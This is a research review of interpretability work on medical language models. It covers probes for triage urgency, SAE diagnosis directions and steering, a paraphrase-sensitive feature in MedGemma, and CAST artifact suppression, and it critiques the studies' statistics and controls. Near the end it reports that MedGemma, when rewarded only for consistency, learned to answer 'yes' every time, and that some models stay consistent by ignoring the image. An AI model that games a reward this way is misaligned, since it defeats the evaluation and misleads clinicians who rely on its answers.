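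### Knowing and answering

In both triage studies, urgency could be read from the text of a case, and a wrong recorded answer didn't prove that the model had failed to recognize it. A broader list of phrases recovered 40 of the hazards that Qwen 2.5 had supposedly missed, and rearranging four options raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 15 points. Neither change gave the model new medical information. These results don't show that the models knew the answers they got wrong, because the probes in both studies could have relied on vocabulary or other clues that the models never used.

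Gemma 3 4B has the clearest mismatch between the urgency probe and the model's answers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on the last token, but in 1,380 prompts with rearranged options, the model chose the emergency room only twice. In both formats, it failed all four cases for which emergency care was the only acceptable answer. Its overall accuracy hides this, because seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was also acceptable in the other 24 emergency cases.

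Tests that don't measure activations can also show a gap between recognizing evidence and acting on it. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) describes tests of clinical AI agents that follow patients over time. The agents were better at recognizing relevant evidence than at inferring the patient's condition or choosing what to do next. Models that ranked high on recognizing evidence also tended to rank high on using it (rank correlation 0.80), but recognition was less correlated with choosing the next action (0.37).

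Bazzani and Mossing offer a better way to measure information that is in a model's activations but missing from its answers. They asked Qwen3 8B about a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. They gave the model either the text or natural-language descriptions of its activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings. Both conditions measure the same model's accuracy on the same question, so there is no need to subtract sensitivity from AUROC. However, a trained language model wrote the descriptions and may have added some of its own inferences.

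Fraile Navarro and colleagues next plan to test whether the last token causes the format effect by copying its activation from a free-text run into a letter run and checking whether the answer changes. Basu and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and using the probe as a separate alarm that sends risky cases to a human. This could work even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. But the alarm would have to work on real messages. These contained only 12 of the hazards, and the probe's 15 errors could include all 12.

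## Diagnosis directions in eleven models

The two triage studies had only 400 and 60 labeled cases. Hospital records offer many more, because hospitals assign diagnosis codes to each stay for billing. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used these codes in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* and found directions representing broad groups of diseases in all eleven open models they examined. Adding the direction for the correct group made the five Qwen models noticeably more likely to choose that group but had little effect in most of the six Gemma models.

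### Billing codes as labels

The notes are discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 of them from one Boston hospital, with identifying details removed. According to MIMIC's documentation for *diagnoses_icd*, the table of codes, trained people read the signed notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The ICD groups thousands of specific codes into chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory diseases.

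Vaidyanathan and colleagues labelled each note with the chapter of its main code, which gave them 17 disease groups. They used at most 1,000 notes per group, for a total of 8,617. They built the directions and chose all settings on one half of the notes, then measured the results on the other half, with no patient in both.

Billing codes are easy to obtain as labels, but they contain errors. In *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026) checked 445 records at a Malaysian teaching hospital and found that 76.4 percent had the right main code. The figure was 81 percent when the discharge summary clearly stated the main diagnosis and 40 percent when it didn't. Chapters should be more reliable than exact codes, because a wrong code can still belong to the right chapter. Billing rules can also distort the order of the codes.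 For a patient with sepsis, for example, the infectious agent must be listed first and sepsis second.

The chapter list in the study's appendix has a more serious problem. It splits diseases of the nervous system and sense organs into two groups, leaves out injuries, and pairs the last 11 names with the wrong codes. For example, it gives circulatory diseases the codes 460 to 519, which belong to respiratory diseases. The group sizes also add up to 9,217 instead of 8,617. The models' prompt contains the same list. Most of the models did far better than chance, so the labels can't be completely scrambled, but it is unclear which notes some of the groups contained.

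### From codes to directions

For each note, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens and used an SAE to convert the average into feature strengths $z$. They subtracted the mean strengths in all other notes from the mean strengths in notes from group $C$, then used the SAE's decoder to turn the result back into a vector in the model's activation space:

$$v_C = W_{\text{out}}\left(\bar{z}_C - \bar{z}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

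Suppose an SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their mean strengths are 2, 1 and 5 in notes about heart disease, and 1, 1 and 0 in other notes. The differences are 1, 0 and 5, which gives

$$v_C = 1 \cdot (1, 0) + 0 \cdot (0, 1) + 5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4)$$

Decoding before subtracting gives the same result. The average reconstruction is (5, 5) for the heart notes and (1, 1) for the others, so the difference is again (4, 4). This direction is therefore a difference of means computed from the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. It differs from the ordinary difference of means only by what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

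That explains why the directions reappeared with a new SAE, even though two SAEs can have mostly different features. The researchers trained the new SAE on II-Medical-8B, a medical version of Qwen3 8B, and compared its 17 directions with those from the existing Qwen SAE. The cosine similarity averaged 0.835, with a minimum of 0.784. Any two SAEs that reconstruct the activations well should give similar directions, whatever features they contain. The result is therefore good evidence that the directions are reproducible, but not that the individual features are. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the features whose mean strengths differ most, so its directions may depend more on the particular SAE.

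A difference of means exists for almost any grouping of notes, so finding 17 directions doesn't show that a model itself divides diseases into 17 chapters. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a model trained on coded MIMIC-IV records learned disease groupings that differ from the ICD's.

### How readable the diagnosis is

To measure readability, the researchers found the single SAE feature that best separated each disease group from the rest. At the best layer, that feature's AUROC on held-out notes was 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe on the whole activation reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so one feature captures much of the information a probe can use.

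The scores were almost as high in the earliest layers, which mostly reflect the words a note contains. The notes include the diagnosis, because the researchers left in the section headed "Discharge Diagnosis". Vaidyanathan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the high early scores as a sign of a circuit that runs through the whole network.

The groups would probably remain distinguishable without the stated diagnosis. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, removed the sections stating the diagnosis from MIMIC-IV notes and trained probes to distinguish seven diagnosis categories. Using the notes and structured data together, the probes were 88.9 percent accurate. Also masking words such as "sepsis" and "heart failure" made no significant difference. However, LAAT, a much simpler text classifier, reached 88.4 percent from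 the notes alone. The rest of a note therefore contains much information about the diagnosis, and extracting it doesn't require a large language model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether their features respond specifically to a disease group by counting how many of the ten best features for each group were active on different kinds of text. The table gives averages for the five Qwen models.

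| Text | Active features out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the same group | 10 |
| A diagnosis alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| The name of the group | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Full notes from a neighboring group | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sports and food | 0 to 0.016 |

They conclude that the features respond to a patient's clinical situation, not just to vocabulary. The short texts are weak evidence for this, because a long note gives a feature many more chances to activate than a three-word diagnosis. Notes from neighboring groups are a fairer comparison, and the low numbers there suggest specificity.

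But the researchers seem to have assumed the 10 in the first row, because they had chosen these features for their high AUROC. A feature that was active on every note in its own group and on only 5 percent of other notes would have an AUROC of at least 0.95, higher than the best score in any of the models. The features must therefore be inactive on many notes in their own group or active on many notes from more distant groups.

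The directions also worked on excerpts from a collection of patient questions, though less well than on hospital notes. To measure how much performance carried over, the researchers subtracted 0.5, the AUROC for guessing, from both scores, then divided the result for the questions by the result for the notes. Qwen3.5 27B had an AUROC of 0.868 on the notes and 0.815 on the questions, so it retained 0.315/0.368, or 86 percent. Qwen3 8B retained 45 percent, with an AUROC of 0.630 on the questions. This test covered only the five Qwen models, but the directions did better than chance in all of them, so they don't depend entirely on one hospital's style of writing.

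### Pushing the model toward the right letter

To test whether the directions affect a diagnosis, the researchers gave each model a note and asked which of 17 lettered groups the main diagnosis belonged to. They added the correct group's direction to the last token's activation and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter.

The table gives the results in percentage points. The last column shows the results after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length. For three of the Qwen models, the researchers measured this value at slightly different settings, so it doesn't follow exactly from the column before it.

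| Model | Probability before | Change | Change beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 37.6% | +6.85 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, base | 46.5% | +5.15 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 42.2% | +6.92 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 58.1% | +4.06 | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 11.1% | +7.80 | +6.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 9.9% | +0.58 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 44.3% | +1.54 | +1.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 48.3% | +0.57 | −0.3 |
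| Gemma 3 27B, base | 32.1% | +0.15 | +3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat | 55.3% | +0.14 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.6% | +1.93 | +2.5 |

The Qwen results are good evidence that the directions can influence the choice of group, but they don't show that adding a direction is a usable way to correct the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which direction to add.

The Gemma results are much weaker. For both Gemma 3 27B models, the 95 percent confidence interval included zero (−0.05 to +0.36 points). In MedGemma 4B, random directions did slightly better than the correct one. The SAE may be part of the reason, because it was trained on the ordinary Gemma model.

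The last column overstates the effect in the two base Gemma models. In Gemma 3 4B, random directions lowered the probability by 3.5 points and the diagnosis direction raised it by 0.6, a difference of 4.1. Most of this "concept-specific" effect is damage from the random directions. A diagnosis direction might cause less damage simply because activations often vary along it in ordinary text.

The study used four controls, but it gives figures for only some of them:

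| Control | What the researchers changed | Explanation it tests | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | They assigned notes to groups at random before building the direction | The procedure finds a helpful direction whatever the labels | No figures |
| Wrong concept | They added another disease group's direction | Any push toward medical content helps | No figures for this task |
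| Random direction | They added a random vector of equal length | Any disturbance helps | See the last column above |
| Answer letter | They added the final matrix's vector for the correct letter | The direction encodes the letter, not the disease | No similar effect, and a cosine of 0.003 with the diagnosis directions in Qwen3 8B |

The missing figures for the wrong-concept control matter most, because another disease group's direction should be about as natural for the model as the correct one. If the other group's direction helped much less, the effect would have to come from the particular diagnosis. The answer-letter explanation was already unlikely, because the researchers built the directions from the notes' tokens, which came before the lettered list in the prompt.

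The strengths may also have been too low for Gemma. All six Gemma models did best at 100, the highest strength tested. In a later experiment, the typical difference between disease groups had a length of 667 in Gemma 3 4B and 18 in Qwen3 8B, so the same strength can be a far smaller relative change in Gemma.

II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98 percent of notes, although its activations separated the disease groups well. In a separate test, steering raised the probability of the correct letter from 6.2 to 13.5 percent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe this as rescuing a model that knows the diagnosis but can't express it. Even with steering, however, the correct letter was much less likely than in most of the other models without steering. Their own figures, 5.7 points for the direction and 1.6 for random directions, also make the effect less than four times that of random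 directions, not about 35 times as they report.

The SAE seems to have helped with steering. At layer 25 of Qwen3 8B and a strength of 30, the SAE-based direction raised the correct letter's probability by 3.8 points, while an ordinary difference of means lowered it by 0.5. The researchers suggest that the difference of means includes patterns that accompany a diagnosis but that later layers don't use. If so, the part the SAE failed to reconstruct was mostly unhelpful. This comparison covered only three models, and in Qwen3 30B both directions did serious damage at higher strengths.

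### Different layers for reading and steering

A disease group was almost equally readable throughout the Qwen models, but steering worked best about 60 to 85 percent of the way through. In Qwen3 8B, changing the steering strength moved the correct letter's probability by only 2.2 percentage points around the most readable layer, but by 28.3 points at earlier layers that were about as readable. In Gemma, steering worked best much earlier, between layers 2 and 11.

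Some of the difference may come from using the same steering strengths at every layer, since projections onto the diagnosis directions grew about 130-fold between the first and last layers of Qwen3 8B. The study is also inconsistent about where readability peaks. One AUROC table labels layer 23 of Qwen3 8B the "selected peak layer", and steering also worked best there.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, 2026) studied emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. They made each push a fixed share of the activation's length, which avoided the problem of growing activations. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, emotion was most readable at the final layer, but adding a "joy" direction there had no more effect than adding a random one. Adding it at four earlier layers together raised a classifier's average probability for joy by 55 points, compared with 2 at the final layer.

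The researchers describe this as a 26-fold difference, but it compares four layers with one. Layer 18 alone had an effect of 15 points, about seven times that of the final layer, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The final layer is an extreme case, because no later layers remain to process the change. Still, in all three models the best steering layers fell 48 to 74 percent of the way through, while the most readable layers ranged from 29 to 100 percent. Anyone steering a model should therefore test several layers instead of using the one where a probe works best.

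### Free-text diagnoses and role prompts

Hospital software often knows which department a patient is in, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using this information to choose a direction. To simulate this, they added the direction for the patient's true disease group at every token while a model wrote a diagnosis in its own words. They tested three models on 1,624 notes each. The reported totals imply these numbers of corrected and newly wrong diagnoses:

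| Model | Corrected | Newly wrong | Net gain per hundred notes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 46 | 28 | 1.1 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87 | 49 | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69 | 49 | 1.2 | 0.080 |

Random directions didn't help, and the direction for a wrong disease group made the diagnoses worse. The evidence that steering can correct medical errors is stronger here than in triage, where the attempts failed, but the gains are small and the Gemma result is not statistically significant on its own.

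The test also assumes that the patient's disease group is known with certainty. A patient on an orthopedic ward may have pneumonia, and then the department's direction could make the diagnosis less accurate. Choosing each direction based on the patient's actual department would give a realistic estimate of the benefit.

A simpler method is to name the specialty in the prompt. In the letter task, the researchers told ten of the models that they were specialists in the field matching the patient's diagnosis. This raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points, a statistically significant gain in nine of the ten. Naming the wrong specialty changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in the Qwen models and about two points in the Gemma chat models.

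The researchers conclude that the models followed their own clinical concepts instead of the assigned role. A simpler explanation is that the matching role gives a hint, while a misleading role is easy to ignore when the note states the diagnosis. The matching role also increased the projection onto the correct direction, but naming the specialty might be enough to do that. The study doesn't compare role prompts with steering on free-text diagnoses, the comparison a hospital would need.

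Giving a model a role can also raise its accuracy on some cases and lower it on others. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) told five medical models that they were emergency physicians or nurses. Accuracy rose by up to about 20 points on emergency cases but often fell by about 10 points on primary-care cases.

### Do clinicians prefer answers with stronger activation?

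Vaidyanathan and colleagues finally tested whether the activations could predict which answers clinicians prefer. They gave Qwen3.5 27B orthopedic questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, under three conditions: with no role, as a specialist in the right field, and as a specialist in another field. For each answer, they measured how far the activations pointed along the musculoskeletal direction compared with the average for all 17 groups:

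$$\text{dominance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_t(c^*) - \frac{1}{17}\sum_c p_t(c)\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p_t(c)$ is the projection of token $t$'s activation onto the direction for group $c$, and $c^*$ is the musculoskeletal group. A token whose projection is 5 on the musculoskeletal direction and averages 2 over all groups contributes 3. Before seeing any ratings, the researchers predicted that clinicians would prefer the answer in each pair with the higher dominance.

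Only two raters compared the answers, a senior orthopedic resident and a junior medical student, and neither knew which prompt had produced which answer. After the researchers excluded three cases, 228 comparisons remained, including 34 ties. Without the ties, the prediction matched 55.7 percent of the raters' choices, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.13). It matched 66 percent in the half of comparisons with the larger dominance gaps, and 76 percent (38 of 50) in the quarter with the largest.

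The prediction was therefore right only 45 percent of the time in the half with the smaller gaps. In the second-highest quarter, it was right in 26 of 47 comparisons (55 percent), so only the top quarter shows clear agreement.

The 76 percent figure is promising but exploratory. The researchers fixed the predictions in advance, but their description of the planned analysis doesn't include splitting the comparisons by the size of the gap. The 50 judgments also aren't independent, because both raters judged the same pairs of answers. If the raters had agreed on every pair, the result would amount to 19 of 25 independent judgments, with a p-value of about 0.015 instead of 0.0003, before correcting for choosing the split afterward.

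The type of prompt also predicted the raters' choices. They preferred answers without a role to answers from the wrong specialist by 50 to 20, and to answers from the right specialist by 41 to 23. They preferred the right specialist to the wrong one by 36 to 24. Always choosing the more popular type in each pairing would have matched 127 of the 194 choices, or 65 percent, compared with 56 percent for dominance. This rule is based on the same choices it is tested on, but the figures contradict the researchers' claim that activations were a better guide to quality than the prompts.

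The raters' comments suggest one reason the two might be connected. In several examples the wrong specialist was a hematologist, which tended to steer orthopedic answers toward blood diseases. That shift would both lower the musculoskeletal projection and make the answer less useful. Dominance may therefore partly measure whether an answer stays on topic, which a count of orthopedic terms could also measure.

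The researchers propose using dominance to choose among several answers or to decide when a model should not answer. The results justify a larger study with more clinicians, a gap threshold fixed in advance and a comparison with simple word counts, but they don't yet justify using dominance with patients. The test covers only one model and one specialty, and dominance can't show whether an answer is correct, since an answer could stay entirely on the subject of the knee and still recommend the wrong operation.

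## Features that respond to the wording of medical questions and records

The diagnosis directions reflect the content of a note, but wording alone can also change a medical model's answer, as the answer format did in triage. A vision-language model, which reads images and text, may answer "no" when asked whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax and "yes" when asked whether it shows a collapsed lung, which is another name for the same condition. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured how often this happens and traced part of the problem to one SAE feature in Google's MedGemma 4B. Removing the feature made the answers more consistent, but a model can also give consistent answers by ignoring the image.

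### How often rewording changes the answer

The benchmark pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam with 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it classified as having the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible chest X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 458 of 500 pairs the same way as GPT-5-mini, but the researchers list the lack of formal human review as a limitation.

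A flip is a change of answer when a question is paraphrased. On the US X-rays, flip rates ranged from 3.3 percent for a version of MedGemma 4B fine-tuned to be consistent to 36.8 percent for RadFM, a radiology model. The ordinary MedGemma 4B's rate was 6.7 percent.

These figures are shares of paraphrases. Elsewhere, the paper counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer, so a question with one change among four paraphrases counts as fully flipped instead of 25 percent flipped. By this measure, MedGemma 4B's flip rate is 15.6 percent, which is the baseline for the attempts to reduce flips. The baseline covers 4,407 US questions, but the finished benchmark has only 3,266, so the researchers probably used an earlier version that GPT-5-mini had not filtered. GPT-5-mini rejected 93 percent of the paraphrases that involved negation, the type that caused the most flips,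 so some flips in the baseline may be correct responses to questions whose meaning had changed.

### Finding and patching feature 3818

To find out what changes inside MedGemma, the researchers collected 158 clear flips on US X-rays. They converted the last token's activation at layer 17 of 34 into SAE features for each wording, then subtracted one set of features from the other. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most, and larger changes in it went with larger shifts in the answer (correlation 0.71).

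They then tested whether the feature affects the answer by patching, which means replacing part of the activation in one run with its value from another. Write $z_o$ and $z_p$ for the feature's strength with the original question and the paraphrase, and $d$ for its direction. The patched activation is

$$h' = h_p - (z_p - z_o)\,d$$

This returns feature 3818 to its original strength and leaves everything else about the paraphrase's activation unchanged. The researchers measured the effect on the margin, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the same two researchers give an example:

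| Question | Feature 3818 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there pleural effusion?" | 0 | 8.75 |
| "Is pleural fluid present?" | 268 | −0.625 |
| The second question, patched | 0 | 2.0 |

The rewording lowered the margin by 9.375, and patching restored 2.625, or 28 percent of that drop. This changed the answer back to "yes" because the rewording had left the margin only just below zero.

Across the 158 cases, patching restored 45 percent of the margin on average but reversed only 23 flips (15 percent). Reversing a flip requires the margin to cross zero. If rewording moves the margin from 3 to −3, restoring 45 percent brings it only to −0.3, and the answer is still "no". In 43 cases, patching restored less than a quarter of the margin. The feature had usually changed less in those cases, so something else must have caused most of the shift.

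The controls for patching are weak. Patching 158 pairs without a flip barely moved the margin, but if the feature hardly changes between two wordings, the patch subtracts almost nothing. In the pleural effusion example, ten other features restored an average of 8 percent, but the researchers chose features that changed very little. Features that changed as much as the patched one would have been a fairer comparison.

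### Two conflicting labels

*PSF-Med* describes feature 3818 as a response to formal language that makes MedGemma more cautious. The companion paper rejects that description and concludes that the feature distinguishes questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out. Its own measurements don't fully support either label:

| Question | Feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Does this show pneumothorax?" | 296 |
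| "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" | 0 |
| "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" | 0 |
| "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?" | 185 |
| "Is there evidence of mass?" | 0 |
| "Can you see a tumor?" | 140 |

If the feature detects formality, it should be more active on "pulmonary nodules" than on "lumps". If it detects questions about presence, it should be active on all but the second question. The patching results hold whatever the feature detects, but the explanation that formal wording makes MedGemma cautious requires it to detect formality.

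### Which Gemma the SAE belongs to

MedGemma 4B and the SAE, which comes from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, are both based on Gemma 3, not Gemma 2 as *PSF-Med* states. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) names Gemma 3 as the base model, and Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page lists Gemma 3 4B for the SAEs that the researchers used. The original Gemma Scope, which Ahsan and Wallace used to study race, was for Gemma 2. The SAE and the model therefore match better than the paper suggests, and the mistake doesn't affect the results. Although Google trained the SAE on the ordinary chat model instead of MedGemma, the SAE reproduced over 99 percent of the variation in MedGemma's activations on text prompts.

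Another error does affect a conclusion. The paper compares "feature 3818" at seven layers and reports that it is most active at layer 17. But each layer has its own SAE, so number 3818 generally refers to an unrelated feature at each one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists matching features across layers as an open problem. Its collection also includes layer 17 SAEs trained with other seeds, for one combination of size and sparsity, so researchers could check whether a similar feature appears in them.

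### Setting the feature to zero

To reduce flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan ablated feature 3818 by clamping it to zero on every question. They compared this with clamping a feature of similar strength that didn't predict flips, and with rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" The table gives percentages for the US questions.

| Method | Questions flipped | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image |
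|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.6 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
| Control feature set to zero | 15.4 | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8 | 76.9 | 63.1 |
| Question rewritten | 12.4 | 77.6 | 65.9 |
| Feature 3818 set to zero and question rewritten | 9.2 | 76.1 | 62.4 |

Clamping reduced flips by 31 percent but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. On 4,407 questions, that is about 210 fewer flips and 57 more wrong answers. On the Spanish X-rays, flips fell by 20 percent and accuracy by 1.5 points. These results are better evidence than the patching results because they cover many more questions and a second dataset, and include a matched control. The researchers didn't check whether the extra errors were false alarms or missed findings, which have very different consequences for patients.

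Rewriting the questions should have worked better than it did. MedGemma always chose its most likely next token, so two wordings that are rewritten as the same sentence must get the same answer. The remaining flips must come from wordings the rewriting rules didn't recognize or matched to different findings. A better list of synonyms might therefore outperform clamping without changing the model's activations.

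### Steady answers that ignore the image

A model that answers "yes" to every question never flips its answer when a question is reworded. LLaVA-Rad, another radiology model, came close to this on a set of Spanish X-rays for which 81 percent of the correct answers were "yes". In *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan report that it flipped on only 1.5 percent of questions and was 83 percent accurate, but 98.5 percent of its answers stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed.

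In its blank-image test, *PSF-Med* replaced each X-ray with a plain image and counted how many answers stayed the same. It also swapped in another patient's X-ray. The table gives percentages for questions about whether a finding is present.

| Measure | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped | 18.2 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4 | 85.0 | 71.2 |
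| Different answer with another patient's X-ray | 30.8 | 19.6 | 26.4 |

MedGemma 27B changed its answers half as often as the 4B model, but they depended less on the X-ray. CheXagent changed its answers most often, yet they depended less on the X-ray than MedGemma 4B's did, so the results don't show a simple trade-off between consistency and use of the X-ray.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the X-ray. Suppose half of the real X-rays show the finding, and a perfect reader correctly answers "no" for every blank image. Its answers for the real and blank images will match whenever the finding is absent, so 50 percent agreement is compatible with perfect use of the image. The differences between models are more informative than the percentages. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a similar problem in six benchmarks, three of them medical. On all six, models' accuracy without images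 was greater than the accuracy they gained from seeing them.

Training a model to be consistent can make it rely less on the image. The versions in *Consistent but Dangerous* used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to a model's fixed weights, and rewarded giving the same answer to different wordings. These results, in percent, come from 98 US questions for MedGemma and 78 for LLaVA-Rad:

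| Model | Questions flipped | Same answer without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 42.9 | 55 |
| MedGemma 4B, layers 15–19 trained | 20.4 | 65 |
| MedGemma 4B, all layers trained | 4.1 | 81 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8 | 79 |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 21.8 | 68 |

The paper instead emphasizes the share of answers that were both steady and unaffected by removing the image, which rose from 25.5 to 78.6 percent in MedGemma. Part of that rise is automatic, because only steady answers can count and MedGemma's answers became steadier. The last column avoids this problem and still shows MedGemma relying less on the image as it became more consistent. LLaVA-Rad improved on both consistency and image use, so a model can become more consistent without relying less on the image.

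### CAST: documentation artifacts in hospital notes

Models that read hospital records can also rely on wording or formatting that has little to do with the patient, such as a template or the layout of a list. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) introduce CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), a method for suppressing such artifacts during fine-tuning. They tested it only on predicting, from an intensive-care patient's discharge note, whether the patient would die within 30 days of leaving the hospital. Only about 1,830 of the 49,832 MIMIC-IV notes were positive cases.

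Mu and Chen trained SAEs on the activations of two small models already trained on clinical text, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten passages that activated each feature most, and used it to describe the feature, categorize it and label it as related or unrelated to mortality. They repeated this three times and suppressed a feature only if all three runs labeled it unrelated to mortality and an artifact of formatting or of removing patients' names and dates. Such features include those for line breaks, checkboxes and the placeholders that replace names. Requiring three matching labels guards against random variation, but not against a mistake that Gemini makes every time, and no clinicians checked the labels.

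CAST subtracts the suppressed features from the activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in A} z_j d_j$$

Here $A$ is the set of artifact features, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the strength and direction of feature $j$. The layers up to that point stay fixed, and the later layers learn to predict death from the edited activations. Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the artifacts from the text beforehand. The table gives AUROC with top-k SAEs.

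| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from the text | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

The gains are small and depend on the measure. The researchers compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning eight times, including tests with a second type of SAE. CAST significantly improved AUROC in four of these comparisons, and F1 in five when the alarm threshold was fixed at 0.5. When the researchers chose the best threshold for each method on separate data, none of the F1 gains was significant. They also trained each model with only one seed, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

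CAST also beat two other SAE-based methods in most comparisons, but those methods kept the language model fixed and trained only a simple classifier. Without training on the task, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.324, about the same as the best CAST model at the fixed threshold.

Predicted risks became more realistic in seven of the eight comparisons. However, training had given extra weight to the rare deaths, which tends to inflate every predicted risk. A standard recalibration step might correct much of that inflation without an SAE.

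In a further test on ClinicalBERT, suppressing artifact features improved the predictions, while suppressing an equal number of mortality-related features made them worse. This suggests that the choice of features matters, but a comparison with random features would show whether the artifact labels helped. CAST also needs testing at another hospital, because the second dataset, MIMIC-III, comes from the same hospital as the first. Another hospital's templates could expose a model's reliance on artifacts.

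CAST also lists the features that most influenced each prediction. Its estimates of their influence closely matched the effects of removing them (average rank correlation 0.976 on 30 notes), but the features' names can mislead. One feature that raised predicted risk is labeled "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease, but its example passage is about fever, "worsening pain" and drainage. The appendix includes a feature for a soft abdomen, usually a reassuring finding, that raised predicted risk more than any feature in the main text. A doctor who read only the list in the main text would think too well of the model's reasoning.

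### Removing a feature at run time or through training

Clamping needs no labeled answers or retraining, adds about 2 percent to MedGemma's running time, and can be switched off. But the model's later layers learned to work with the feature, and the same information may still reach the answer another way, as seems to have happened when researchers ablated race features.

Fine-tuning can change the rest of the computation too. In the companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned MedGemma with LoRA, rewarding both consistency and correct answers. The number of questions with flipped answers fell from 23 to 7 of 158, and accuracy went from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The reward for correct answers was essential, because when they rewarded only consistency, MedGemma learned to answer "yes" every time.

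Knowing the location of feature 3818 did not help in choosing which layers to train. Training layers 15 to 19, around the feature, reduced the average difference in margin between wordings by 80 percent, while training layers 5 to 9, chosen at random, reduced it by 84 percent.

CAST combines the two approaches because it keeps subtracting the artifact features after training. The later layers can adapt to the loss of these features, but they might also learn to recover the same information from the remaining features or from whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Training a probe to recognize templates from the edited activations would show how much of that information is left.

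The 31 percent reduction from clamping and the 70 percent reduction from LoRA come from different sets of questions, so they don't show which method is better. Clamping also made MedGemma's answers slightly more dependent on the image. The companion paper doesn't report a blank-image test for the model trained on both consistency and correct answers, so some of that model's larger improvement could come from relying more on the text.
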